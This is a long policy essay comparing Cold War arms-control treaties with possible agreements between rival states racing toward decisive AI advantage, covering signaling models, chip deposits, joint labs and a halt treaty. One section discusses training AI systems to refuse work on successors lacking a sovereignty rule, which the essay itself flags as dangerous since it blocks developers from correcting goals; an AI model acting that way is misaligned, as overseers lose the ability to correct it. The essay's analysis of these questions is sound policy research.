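By 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty preserved this vulnerability by forbidding either side to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could defend two sites, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that these limits left both sides' retaliatory missiles able to get through.

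A country's missile defense threatens its rival because it works best after the country has carried out a successful first strike. Suppose the rival has 2,000 warheads and the country can intercept 95% of the warheads fired at it. If the rival fires them all, 100 get through. If the country first destroys 1,800 of them, only 10 of the remaining 200 get through. Each side might therefore fear that the other was building a defense in order to attack.

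This treaty restricted missile defenses, which had great potential value, but neither side thought it could obtain that value at the time. Extra warheads and decoys would have been cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, so a race would probably have left both sides poorer and no safer. The United States even closed its one permitted site in the mid-1970s.

Cheating was also slow and easy to see. A nationwide defense needed large radars that took years to build, and the treaty forbade hiding them from satellites. In 1988, the American missile defense agency estimated that even if the treaty ended immediately, the Soviet Union could not finish a nationwide system until after 2000. The United States could respond by adding warheads and decoys long before then.

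The two governments set up a commission to discuss suspected breaches privately. In 1973 and 1974, for example, American intelligence noticed a Soviet air-defense radar operating during missile defense tests. The United States raised the matter, the activity soon stopped, and the two sides later agreed on what counted as a forbidden test. Such a commission lets a government respond to ambiguous activity without ending the agreement.

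In July 1983 an American satellite found a breach that was harder to settle, a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, and this one was far inland. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that builders had already worked on it for several years and that it could begin operating in 1987. The radar could have helped direct a nationwide defense, though several former American officials thought a single vulnerable radar would matter little.

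Soviet officials told the Americans that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note, Katayev (1986), a Soviet arms control official, conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty. American officials disagreed about how to react. A 1987 document in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* records arguments against declaring a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify ending a treaty. The Soviets said that they had stopped work, and they had hinted that they would dismantle the radar as part of a new arms treaty, in effect asking for something in return for complying with the existing one.

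The Soviet foreign minister admitted in October 1989 that the radar was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. This was more than six years after the satellite found it. The delay was tolerable because one radar did not amount to a missile defense. If an AI project could bring a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) within a year of being discovered, a dispute that long would end years too late to save the victim.

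In 1985 the Reagan administration reinterpreted the treaty, announcing that its ban on developing and testing space-based defenses did not cover new technologies such as lasers. Most of the treaty's American negotiators disagreed, and Congress resisted the change. The treaty had included a statement about systems "based on other physical principles", but its drafters could not foresee every argument about what those words allowed. An AI agreement would face such arguments much sooner, because the technology changes faster.

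The treaty ended in 2002, when the United States used its right to withdraw. President Bush said in December 2001 that the treaty hindered defense against terrorists and "rogue" states (*Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2001). The State Department sent the required six months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" that had endangered America's supreme interests. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia had a far smaller economy than the United States.

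Russia had little leverage to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* notes that Moscow had threatened to leave START, a treaty reducing nuclear arms, if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. When the United States withdrew, Russia stayed in START and abandoned only START II, a later treaty that had never taken effect. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, because Russian missiles could penetrate any missile defense.

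A non-exclusion agreement would have to survive a situation much like the withdrawal, in which one party grew much stronger and stopped accepting the limit. Russia remained safe because it still had thousands of warheads, which the treaty had never required it to give up. This supports letting the loser of an AI race keep its deterrent.

The two exits also show that a notice period should be judged together with the time the departing state then needs to build what the treaty limited. After Japan gave notice, its rivals had two years before the treaty ended and several more before a new battleship was ready. After the American notice, Russia had six months plus the many years it would take to build a large defense. In the earlier example of an AI breach, a rival needed nine months to respond, including three to detect the breach. If the withdrawal were open, the rival would need only the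 other six. If automated research cut breakout time to five weeks, the notice period would have to be about five months for the two together to last six months. The notice period would also help only if the departing state had to keep observing the limits and admitting inspectors until it ended.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that a British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text.

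The United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had already ended its offensive biological weapons program in November 1969, when, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, his government faced growing criticism for using tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The country also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971, months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them run by a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest ever undertaken. Leitenberg writes that at least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands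 of tons of agents within a year of an order.

Other governments saw signs of the program but could not prove what they meant. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A party that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The program's true size became known only after scientists defected (Chas, 2022). The first, the director of a major laboratory, reached Britain in October 1989, almost 18 years after the expansion began.

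Exposure did not end the program either. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the program but repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but left the officials who ran it in their posts. Russia agreed to let foreign experts visit its military laboratories, then obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

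The breach was enormous, but it did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. Leitenberg found that its biological weapons could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and would have been aimed at Europe and China. The Western powers also kept their nuclear deterrents. They could survive being deceived for 18 years, but a state deceived about a project to build superintelligence might not survive.

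Without inspections, honest governments also could not prove that they were honest. After 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons program. They meant to mislead Soviet scientists, and they stopped in 1971 when senior officials found out. Leitenberg concludes from interviews that the messages did not influence the Soviet decision to cheat, but the Soviet government had no inspectors who could have checked whether they were true. A government may not even know what its own agencies are doing. Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and his colleagues about the Soviet program.

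Later attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, the United States withdrew its support for a draft protocol in 2001, partly because it thought the protocol would create a false belief that inspectors could verify compliance. This objection was serious because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons.

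### How the five agreements compare

The table applies the five questions to the main limit in each agreement.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Speed | Visibility | What the victim could do | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Low: remote bases and doubtful claims | Slow | High: open to inspection | Build its own bases and revive its own claims | Still in force |
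| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 (ban on appropriation) | Very low at the time, perhaps higher with mining | Slow | High | Ignore the claim and land anyway | Still in force |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Moderate: a few more battleships | Slow: several years per ship | High for ships, lower for their exact size | Build more ships | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired in 1936 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Potentially high, but only with a defense that worked | Slow: about a decade | High: large radars | Add warheads and decoys | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
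| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Moderate: a large arsenal of uncertain military use | Fast once the plants existed: within a year | Very low | Protest, and rely on nuclear deterrence | Still in force despite the Soviet breach |

No cheater in these cases could have gained permanent dominance quickly, secretly and without the victim being able to respond. A promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage would have to hold under all of those conditions at once. The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest match on secrecy, and one of its main parties violated it from the start.

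The three agreements still in force could easily make such promises look more reliable than they are. States tend to sign limits on what they value least. American officials had judged Antarctica nearly worthless before they agreed to share it, and the United States had given up biological weapons before it signed a ban on them. Staying in force is also a poor measure of success, since the Biological Weapons Convention did so despite the largest known violation of it.

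Counting all signed agreements together could greatly overstate how often limits on decisive things hold. Suppose states consider 100 possible limits, half on things of little value and half on things that could decide a war. They sign 40 of the first kind, of which 36 hold, and only 5 of the second kind, of which 1 holds. A historian who counted every signed agreement would find that 37 out of 45, or 82%, had held, but only 20% of the agreements about something decisive would have held.

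The Washington and ABM treaties are better evidence, because they limited weapons that the signatories took very seriously. The Washington treaty lasted about 14 years and the ABM treaty about 30. Both sets of limits survived while the parties could watch each other and respond in time, and ended when one government decided it would do better without them.

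## Ways for the leader to bind itself

A state that leads in AI could try to arrange in advance that it would gain nothing by breaking its promise to a rival, or would be unable to break it. Patell and Guest give the fullest account of how the United States might do this, and most of their ideas would apply to any leader.

The leader could try to bind itself in two ways. With a *costly signal*, a state gives something up, which conveys its intentions or changes its incentives. Mobilizing troops in a crisis does both, since the expense is evidence that a government is serious and the troops improve its odds in a war. A *foreclosure guarantee* is a step the leader takes now that makes it very difficult or impossible to exclude others later, even if it then wants to.

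### Why a decisive advantage makes promises hard to believe

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) creates two obstacles for such promises. Patell and Guest call one the *power shift* problem, in which the gains from dominance may be far larger than any penalty that looks large today. If breaking its word would cost the United States $1 trillion, the penalty would be about 3% of a year's output in a $30 trillion economy. If AI made the economy ten times as large, the same penalty would be only 0.3%.

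Good behavior before the shift is also weak evidence of good behavior after it. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a rising state may cooperate only because others constrain it, and its growing power will loosen those constraints. As the state grows stronger, its promises of restraint become less believable, while its threats to fight become more so.

Yoder adds that convincing gestures of goodwill often make a state less secure, so even an honest state may hold back and look no different from a hostile one. Yoder also argues that a rival may be unable to tell what a gesture means. If the United States shared its medical AI freely, China could not easily tell whether that reflected American intentions in general or only a lack of interest in dominating medicine.

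The other obstacle is *type shift*, Patell and Guest's term for the possibility that a state's intentions change once it has won power. An election can bring in more aggressive leaders, and the current leaders may want more when they can easily take it. No official has ever held the power that a DSA would bring, so even a long record of moderation is a poor guide to how an official would use it.

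### The signaling game

In Patell and Guest's model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, for example by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise. The rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

Suppose that peace is worth 0 to both sides and that a preventive war costs each of them 3. Exclusion costs the rival 8. It brings an aggressive leader 10 and a restrained leader nothing. (These values are invented.) If the penalty for exclusion is 6, an aggressive leader still comes out 4 ahead and breaks its promise. If the penalty is 12, it would end up 2 behind, so it keeps its promise. The promise holds only if

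> penalty ≥ gain from domination

In the model, a rival can't tell whether a leader is restrained or aggressive from its willingness to accept a large penalty for breaking its promise, because both kinds accept, whatever the size of the penalty. An aggressive leader that refuses reveals its intentions and loses 3 in the war that follows. If it accepts, it can do no worse than 0, because it can always keep the promise. A penalty of 12 still keeps the peace, because it makes exclusion unprofitable for any leader.

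Money that the leader spends up front, for example on aid to the rival, neither shows that the leader is restrained nor binds it. A restrained leader would spend at most 3 to avoid a war that would leave it 3 worse off. An aggressive leader would spend up to 13, since it also expects to gain 10 from exclusion, so it will match any sum that a restrained leader is willing to spend. The spending also doesn't change how much the leader gains by excluding its rival later. After spending 12, an aggressive leader ends up at −2 if it excludes its rival and at −12 if it holds back, so exclusion is still better by 10.

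A deposit changes that comparison. If the leader hands over 12 now and gets it back only by keeping its promise, it ends up with −2 if it chooses exclusion and 0 if it holds back.

Scholars first studied such costs in the context of threats. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguished sinking costs, such as paying to mobilize troops, from tying hands, where a state would suffer later if it broke its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two kinds by considering when a state bears the cost and whether the amount depends on what the state does. The table applies all four to an aggressive leader that has obtained a DSA, with a cost of 12.

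| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Result if it excludes its rival | Result if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | −2 | −12 |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | −2 | −12 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | −2 | 0 |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its promise | −2 | 0 |

A deposit is a reducible cost and gives the same results as an ordinary penalty. In practice, the leader hands over a deposit before any breach, whereas a penalty has to be imposed afterwards, and there may be nobody strong enough to impose one on a state with a DSA.

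Quek also tested the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults. All four made a commitment more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. This is mildly encouraging for deposits, but the experiments concerned threats to fight, and foreign leaders may judge a promise of restraint differently.

### When a signal might reveal intentions

The finding that aggressive leaders always copy restrained ones depends on the model's assumptions. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that states can reassure each other with costly signals if trustworthy states will take more risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd's model predicts. Patell and Guest's game does not meet Kydd's condition, because an aggressive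 leader has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack.

Patell and Guest describe one exception. An aggressive leader may fear that if it leaves its DSA unused, the rival will catch up and become a danger. If it expects this to lower its payoff by at least 3, and the penalty for exclusion is at least 13, it has no reason to prefer accepting the penalty to fighting at once. Refusing the penalty would then reveal that the leader is aggressive. But the rival would respond by attacking, so this information would not prevent the war.

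A more hopeful exception arises when the rival has options between war and doing nothing, the only two choices in Patell and Guest's model. In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder model a declining state that can also respond in limited ways ("hassling"), while the rising state chooses how hard to press its advantage. They find that these limited responses prevent war and let the rising state show its intentions credibly by holding back. *Hedging for Better Bets* similarly argues that limited containment makes cooperation harder to fake. In an AI race, the laggard's limited responses might include sanctions and minor cyberattacks. The leader would have to show restraint before it has a DSA, while those responses could still hurt it.

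### Public pledges and legal checks

The leader's simplest option is to make a public promise. A government that breaks one may suffer *audience costs*, the political damage that voters or other countries inflict on it. The United States has already pledged to respect other states' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China.

Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs would restrain a leader with a DSA. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained by it, and other states would have few ways to retaliate. The leader's government might still prefer being admired as a source of prosperity to being seen as a global tyrant, but that preference is probably too weak to make the promise credible on its own.

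Governments also like pledges they can escape. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains flexible language that lets a signatory stay out of an ally's war without violating the treaty. He argues that states avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and that they prefer to sink costs instead. Reiter studies promises to fight, but if the same preference holds for promises of restraint, governments will favor sunk costs, one of the kinds of cost that fail in Patell and Guest's model.

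A pledge is more believable when it comes from a government with a record of restraint. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* recommends more trade and diplomacy and fewer military engagements, which might help build such a record. A president could also appoint officials who have long defended state sovereignty. Neither step binds the next president, but regular diplomacy can renew the pledge as governments change. The leader can also use diplomacy to learn whether its rival believes the pledge. Otherwise, it might find out only when the rival attacks.

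A law could make it harder for a president to use a DSA without the consent of Congress. The existing checks are weak. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without authorization must report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days. But the Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes on Libya did not count as hostilities, and the Trump administration argued that its 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

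AI could widen these gaps. A 2014 bill would have required presidents to consult Congress about combat operations, but only those that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours. It could also be a covert action. A president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but exceptions allow the president to tell only eight senior members of Congress, or to give notice afterwards in a "timely fashion". Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely.

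Congress could set a fixed deadline for these reports. It could also bar any weapon that AI helped to develop from the most secretive category of classified weapons program. But it passed none of the three war powers bills, from 2014, 2021 and 2023, that Patell and Guest discuss. A new law might also alarm the rival by suggesting that the United States expected to have such weapons soon. Even a perfect law would restrain only a president who wanted to exclude a rival against the wishes of Congress.

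### Rules written into AI systems

AI developers write *model specifications*, documents that describe how a system should behave, and train the system to follow them. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other states' sovereignty to these documents. Officials could later delete the rule, so the government might also commit to a public process for changing it, audits whenever someone removes it, and strict limits on access to any version of the system without it.

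A rule that made every American system reliably refuse to help exclude another country would be a foreclosure guarantee, but nobody yet knows how to build such systems. Users have repeatedly found ways around models' refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing. A rival would have to verify that every system it knew about still followed the rule and that no secret system existed without it, both of which are harder to check than the number of chips.

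Developers could instead remove dangerous abilities from their systems, such as the ability to design new weapons or conduct devastating cyberattacks. But these abilities may appear on their own as a system becomes more generally capable, so developers would have to keep removing them. Special hardware in the chips might one day enforce such limits, though the researchers working on it estimated in 2025 that it could take "several years" to develop.

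Neither approach covers ordinary inventions. A system that refused to plan an attack might still help design a lighter battery or a stronger material that people could use in a weapon. A rule broad enough to prevent this would also forbid much useful science.

AI systems also help build their successors, so a rule that binds today's system is worth little if that system will help developers train another one without it. Patell and Guest suggest a possible solution, in which each system refuses to work on a successor unless it will carry the same guarantee, including the duty to pass it on.

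Each generation of AI systems would have to pass the rule on to the next. If each has a 95% chance of passing it on intact, the rule has a 60% chance of surviving ten generations and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. For a 90% chance of surviving ten, each generation would have to succeed about 99% of the time. With automated research, ten generations might not take long. Developers could also get around the rule by using an older system that never had it, or by doing the work themselves.

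This device would be dangerous even if it worked, because it is designed to stop developers from changing one of the AI system's goals, even if that goal turns out to be wrong. Someone could also use the technique to make a malicious principle permanent. Even respect for sovereignty might be a poor principle to make permanent, because it could protect a government that was massacring its own people.

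### Chips held abroad as a deposit

The deposit in the signaling game could be AI chips. The United States would place a large number of its chips in another country and use them remotely. If it tried to exclude its rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This has an ancient precedent in the Peloponnesian Wars, in which, according to Reiter, the warring sides sometimes exchanged hostages to back up a peace agreement.

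Chips have an advantage over money as a deposit because the leader could still use them while they were abroad, and so could leave them there indefinitely. A leader that was due to get money back on a fixed date could wait until then and break its promise. An agreement could also set the deposit's return for some years after the leader reached a certain level of AI, which would give the rival a period of relative safety in which to catch up or negotiate.

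Making the deposit large enough is a harder problem. It has to be worth at least as much to the leader as domination, and domination may be worth more than any number of chips. Today's chips will also lose value as better ones appear, so the leader would have to keep adding new ones. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, or include things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts.

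The leader might also take its deposit back by force. If domination is worth 10 and the leader has an even chance of recovering the chips, the deposit has to be worth 20 to deter it. The host could make recovery less likely by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began, so the leader would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. But a small country that had just seen the leader overpower a nuclear state might prefer to hand the chips back. The rival would be quicker to destroy them, but if it held the chips, it might be tempted to seize them even if the leader hadn't broken the agreement.

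Patell and Guest call deposits of this kind relatively unprecedented. They think the United States is very unlikely today to accept such a deposit or either of the two military devices they propose.

### Weapons that cannot strike first

An *active shield* is a weapon with built-in limits that prevent or restrict its use for attack. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler discussed the idea in 1987. Such a weapon might fire only after its sensors detect an attack, or shut down if it enters a rival's airspace. The closest thing in use today is the lock that stops anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorization, but it restrains individual officers and leaves the armed forces as a whole free to attack.

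The locks would reassure a rival only if it was confident that they worked, that they covered most of the leader's arsenal and that the leader was not building replacements without them. The sensors would also have to be hard to deceive. The leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and the rival might disguise a real attack to keep them locked. When negotiating the conditions for firing, each side would have a reason to push for conditions it secretly knew how to fake.

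A geographic limit is simpler, because it depends only on where the weapon is. But a missile that can never enter a rival's airspace cannot deter that rival from attacking. Malware has no comparable border to cross, so a geographic limit would do little to prevent cyberattacks, which might be the first attacks that AI makes possible.

A weapon that is useless for attack on its own can make an attack with other weapons safer for the attacker, which is why the ABM Treaty limited interceptors. A rival would therefore have to assess the leader's whole arsenal rather than just check that each weapon is harmless on its own.

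### Automatic losses after an attack

Under *automatic degradation*, a first strike by the leader would lock or destroy some of the leader's own assets, such as its AI systems or financial infrastructure. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centers if sensors detect that their owner has struck first. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran is a partial precedent.

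Patell and Guest also suggest that a non-automatic version of this threat may already exist. In 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers known as Volt Typhoon had gained lasting access to critical infrastructure in the United States. China might be able to use this access to shut off power after an American attack.

The leader could evade the penalty by building new AI systems outside the arrangement, though this would take time and money. It might also find a way to cancel the penalty. If nobody could cancel it, a false alarm could be disastrous. If the chance of a false alarm were 2% each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be about 45%. A rival might also fake evidence of an attack to disarm the leader.

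Reiter's history suggests that governments would refuse such a device. He finds that states do not try to make their threats credible by giving computers the power to start a war. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often described as a doomsday machine, did not give a computer that power. Governments would probably be just as reluctant to let a computer disarm them.

### Why partial reassurance may be enough

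None of these devices is likely to completely reassure a rival that is certain the leader wants to use a DSA and will obtain one. But to prevent a war, the leader only has to make waiting look better than attacking. In the signaling game, the rival loses 3 from war and 8 from exclusion, so it waits if it thinks the chance of exclusion is at most 3/8 (37.5%). Patell and Guest derive this limit for the risk that a restrained leader will turn aggressive, but it applies to any doubt about whether exclusion will happen.

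Suppose Chinese officials see a 70% chance that a DSA is possible, a 70% chance that the United States will get one if so, and a 90% chance that it would then use it against China. The overall chance of exclusion is then 44%, which is high enough for China to attack. If pledges, laws and model specifications lowered the chance of hostile use from 90% to 75%, the overall chance would fall to about 37% and China would wait. If China were certain that the United States would get a DSA, these measures would have to lower the chance of hostile use from 90% to 37.5% for China to wait. Weak commitment devices can therefore be useful if the rival already doubts that the leader will get a DSA. If Mazarr is right that AI will advance gradually and unevenly, such doubts may last a long time.

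The limit also depends on how much the rival would lose by attacking. If the rival would lose only 0.5 by stopping the leader's project with a cyberattack, the attack would be worthwhile whenever the chance of exclusion was above about 6%. Measures strong enough to prevent a war may therefore do little to prevent sabotage.

Partial reassurance is also better for the leader than for the laggard. A rival that considers a 37% chance of exclusion low enough to wait still runs that risk. This may be enough for Patell and Guest's purpose, which is to protect the United States from a preventive war, but a laggard that signs a non-exclusion agreement will want more reassurance.

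### What one state can do alone

The United States could adopt many of these devices on its own. It could make pledges, change its war powers laws and put sovereignty rules into its AI systems, although the rules would reassure China more if Chinese inspectors could check them. A deposit of chips would need a host country but not China's consent. Active shields and automatic losses are much harder to arrange alone, because China would have to trust the sensors and accept the definition of an attack.

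Patell and Guest worry that if a state can bind itself, adversaries could threaten war to extract promises that go well beyond respect for sovereignty. A mutual agreement would limit this, since each side would have to accept whatever it demanded of the other.

Patell and Guest leave the design of mutual restraint to future research, but a deposit looks like the easiest device to make mutual. Each side could place chips abroad before anyone knew who would win, and keep using them as long as it kept its promises. The two sides could send the chips in matching stages, as Russia and Ukraine exchanged fuel for warheads, so that neither had to hand over everything first. Equal deposits would be unfair to the laggard, which has fewer chips to spare and is less likely to be able to break the promise. The leader should therefore deposit more, and the agreement should raise its share if its lead grows.

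## Sharing the technology, halting it, or giving enforcement to AI systems

Deposits and similar devices are meant to make the winner keep its promise. Other proposals would keep either side from gaining the power to exclude the other. Rivals could build the most advanced AI together, agree that nobody will build it, or give control of their weapons to an AI system that both trust. These proposals also depend on promises, but most of those promises must be kept before anyone has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), when the other side can still respond to a breach.

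### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world. They call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines, inventions and income that the same models would have produced, whereas a country that builds fewer nuclear missiles can spend the money on housing or schools. But copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could let its rival catch up at once by sharing a copy of its best model.

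A simple promise to share models would not be credible, because a country could secretly develop a better model and share a worse one. Goldstein and Salib would instead have the shared laboratory build the best models. It would combine a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investments into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt a version to each country's politics and values. As long as it stayed ahead of every other developer, each country would know it had access to the best AI available.

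The two countries would also get roughly equal shares of *inference compute*, the computing power that runs finished models. Otherwise, one side might have 10,000 times as many chips as the other and could run 10,000 times as many copies of the same model.

The equal split would probably be the hardest term for the leader to accept. Anthropic, a leading American developer, argues for the opposite policy of defending the US advantage in chips through export controls. In the signing calculation, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would refuse anything less than 7 out of 10, so a 70:30 split of the chips might be the best the laggard could get. The laggard could then run three copies of the model for every seven of the leader's. That is far better than one for every 10,000, but it might not be enough if a modest advantage in chips greatly improves a state's odds.

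An equal split might not keep the two sides equal either. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If they start at the same size, the American economy is about nine times as large as China's after ten years. *AI 2040* deals with this by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. A joint laboratory would need a similar arrangement, or a date for renegotiating the split.

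The obvious way to cheat is to run a better project in secret. Such a project would not have to catch up with the joint laboratory, because the cheating country's researchers would work at the laboratory and could bring home its discoveries. If the secret project adds one month's progress a year to what it copies, it will be a month ahead after a year. That lead hardly matters at an ordinary pace, but if automation makes research ten times as fast, it equals ten months of ordinary progress.

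Goldstein and Salib can reply that the laboratory would have the best researchers and the largest stock of chips, so a rival project would struggle to beat it. This is a good reply while progress depends mainly on human researchers, but it is weaker once AI can do the research, because each country would have the world's best model and about half of the chips for running it, and could use both for its own research. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor both the laboratory and how each country used its share of the chips.

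The main advantage of a joint laboratory is that if one country broke the agreement and the other discovered it early, the other would still be close to the frontier. Each would have kept a copy of the latest model and its own inference chips. However, the host country could seize the laboratory's training chips. The two countries could reduce this risk by dividing the training chips between sites in both.

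### Sharing older discoveries

A leader could instead share some of its discoveries and keep the most advanced ones. In the pact modeled by Stafford and Trager, the laggard stops its own research in return. In their model, each discovery improves ordinary AI and has some chance of producing *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that ends the race. The state that gets there first gains in every later period, while the other loses. Research is expensive and sometimes causes accidents that harm both sides.

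Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the pact ends and both go back to racing. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research. The leader gives up part of the income from its older discoveries but is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

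Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing discoveries works. If the leader only pays, its lead grows until the laggard can no longer catch up, and the leader can then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still has a chance. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the pact.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the sharing pact works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to overtake the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear from a race and stops sharing. This "Goldilocks effect", as they call it, occurs when discoveries are frequent, ordinary AI is moderately valuable, winning the race matters a great deal and each discovery is unlikely to be the decisive one. In the example, the leader has a 40%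 chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being decisive, so the pact lasts 25 periods on average. Governments that expect transformative AI within a year or two would have much less to gain from such a pact.

Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can work without perfect verification. In one version of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. The laggard may still comply, because secret research is expensive and an accident would expose it. Compliance is more likely if transformative AI is far off or accidents are frequent and harmful. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery on a fixed schedule. This arrangement can break down through bad luck, because a leader that has found nothing new may have nothing to share and so appear to be cheating.

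These results are limited because each version hides only one side's actions. Stafford and Trager expect that governments will often need some way to detect cheating on a large scale.

They compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union added guarantees of that access in 1967 and 1968, after other countries objected to the original draft. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. However, some historians doubt that countries agreed to forgo weapons in exchange for this access, and some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance makes countries more likely to seek weapons.

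For a laggard that fears exclusion, the main problem is that the leader never shares the last discovery. The pact guarantees that the leader will win, so the laggard depends on the winner's promise even more than in a race. One could reply that the laggard would be only two discoveries behind and might soon catch up. The model can't test this, because neither side has any further moves once transformative AI arrives.

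Adding a non-exclusion promise could make the leader unwilling to share. If the laggard believed the promise, it would expect to lose less by coming second. When Stafford and Trager reduce that loss from 4 to 1 per period in their example, the laggard is willing to accept the pact at any gap, but the leader is no longer willing to share, whatever the gap. This is because the leader could also lose a race and now has less to fear from one. In this example, the promise would make losing less harmful but bring back the race and its accidents.

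### A halt

A halt to building superintelligence would remove the need to trust whoever wins the race. The most detailed plan for a halt is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵.

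A run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that it uses only permitted methods. Smaller runs need no approval. The draft also requires countries to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to a declared, monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could reach the 10²² threshold in about a week, but they would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

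Limits on computing alone would not stay effective for long. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁶ operations when the treaty is signed would fit under the 10²⁴ limit a little over four years later. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips.

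Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers could receive asylum. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments might be able to monitor many of them. But it concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI without attracting much attention.

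Enforcement begins with an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. According to MIRI's summary, the council acts only by unanimous consent and must approve every short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, a power that resembles the veto Baruch tried to remove in 1946.

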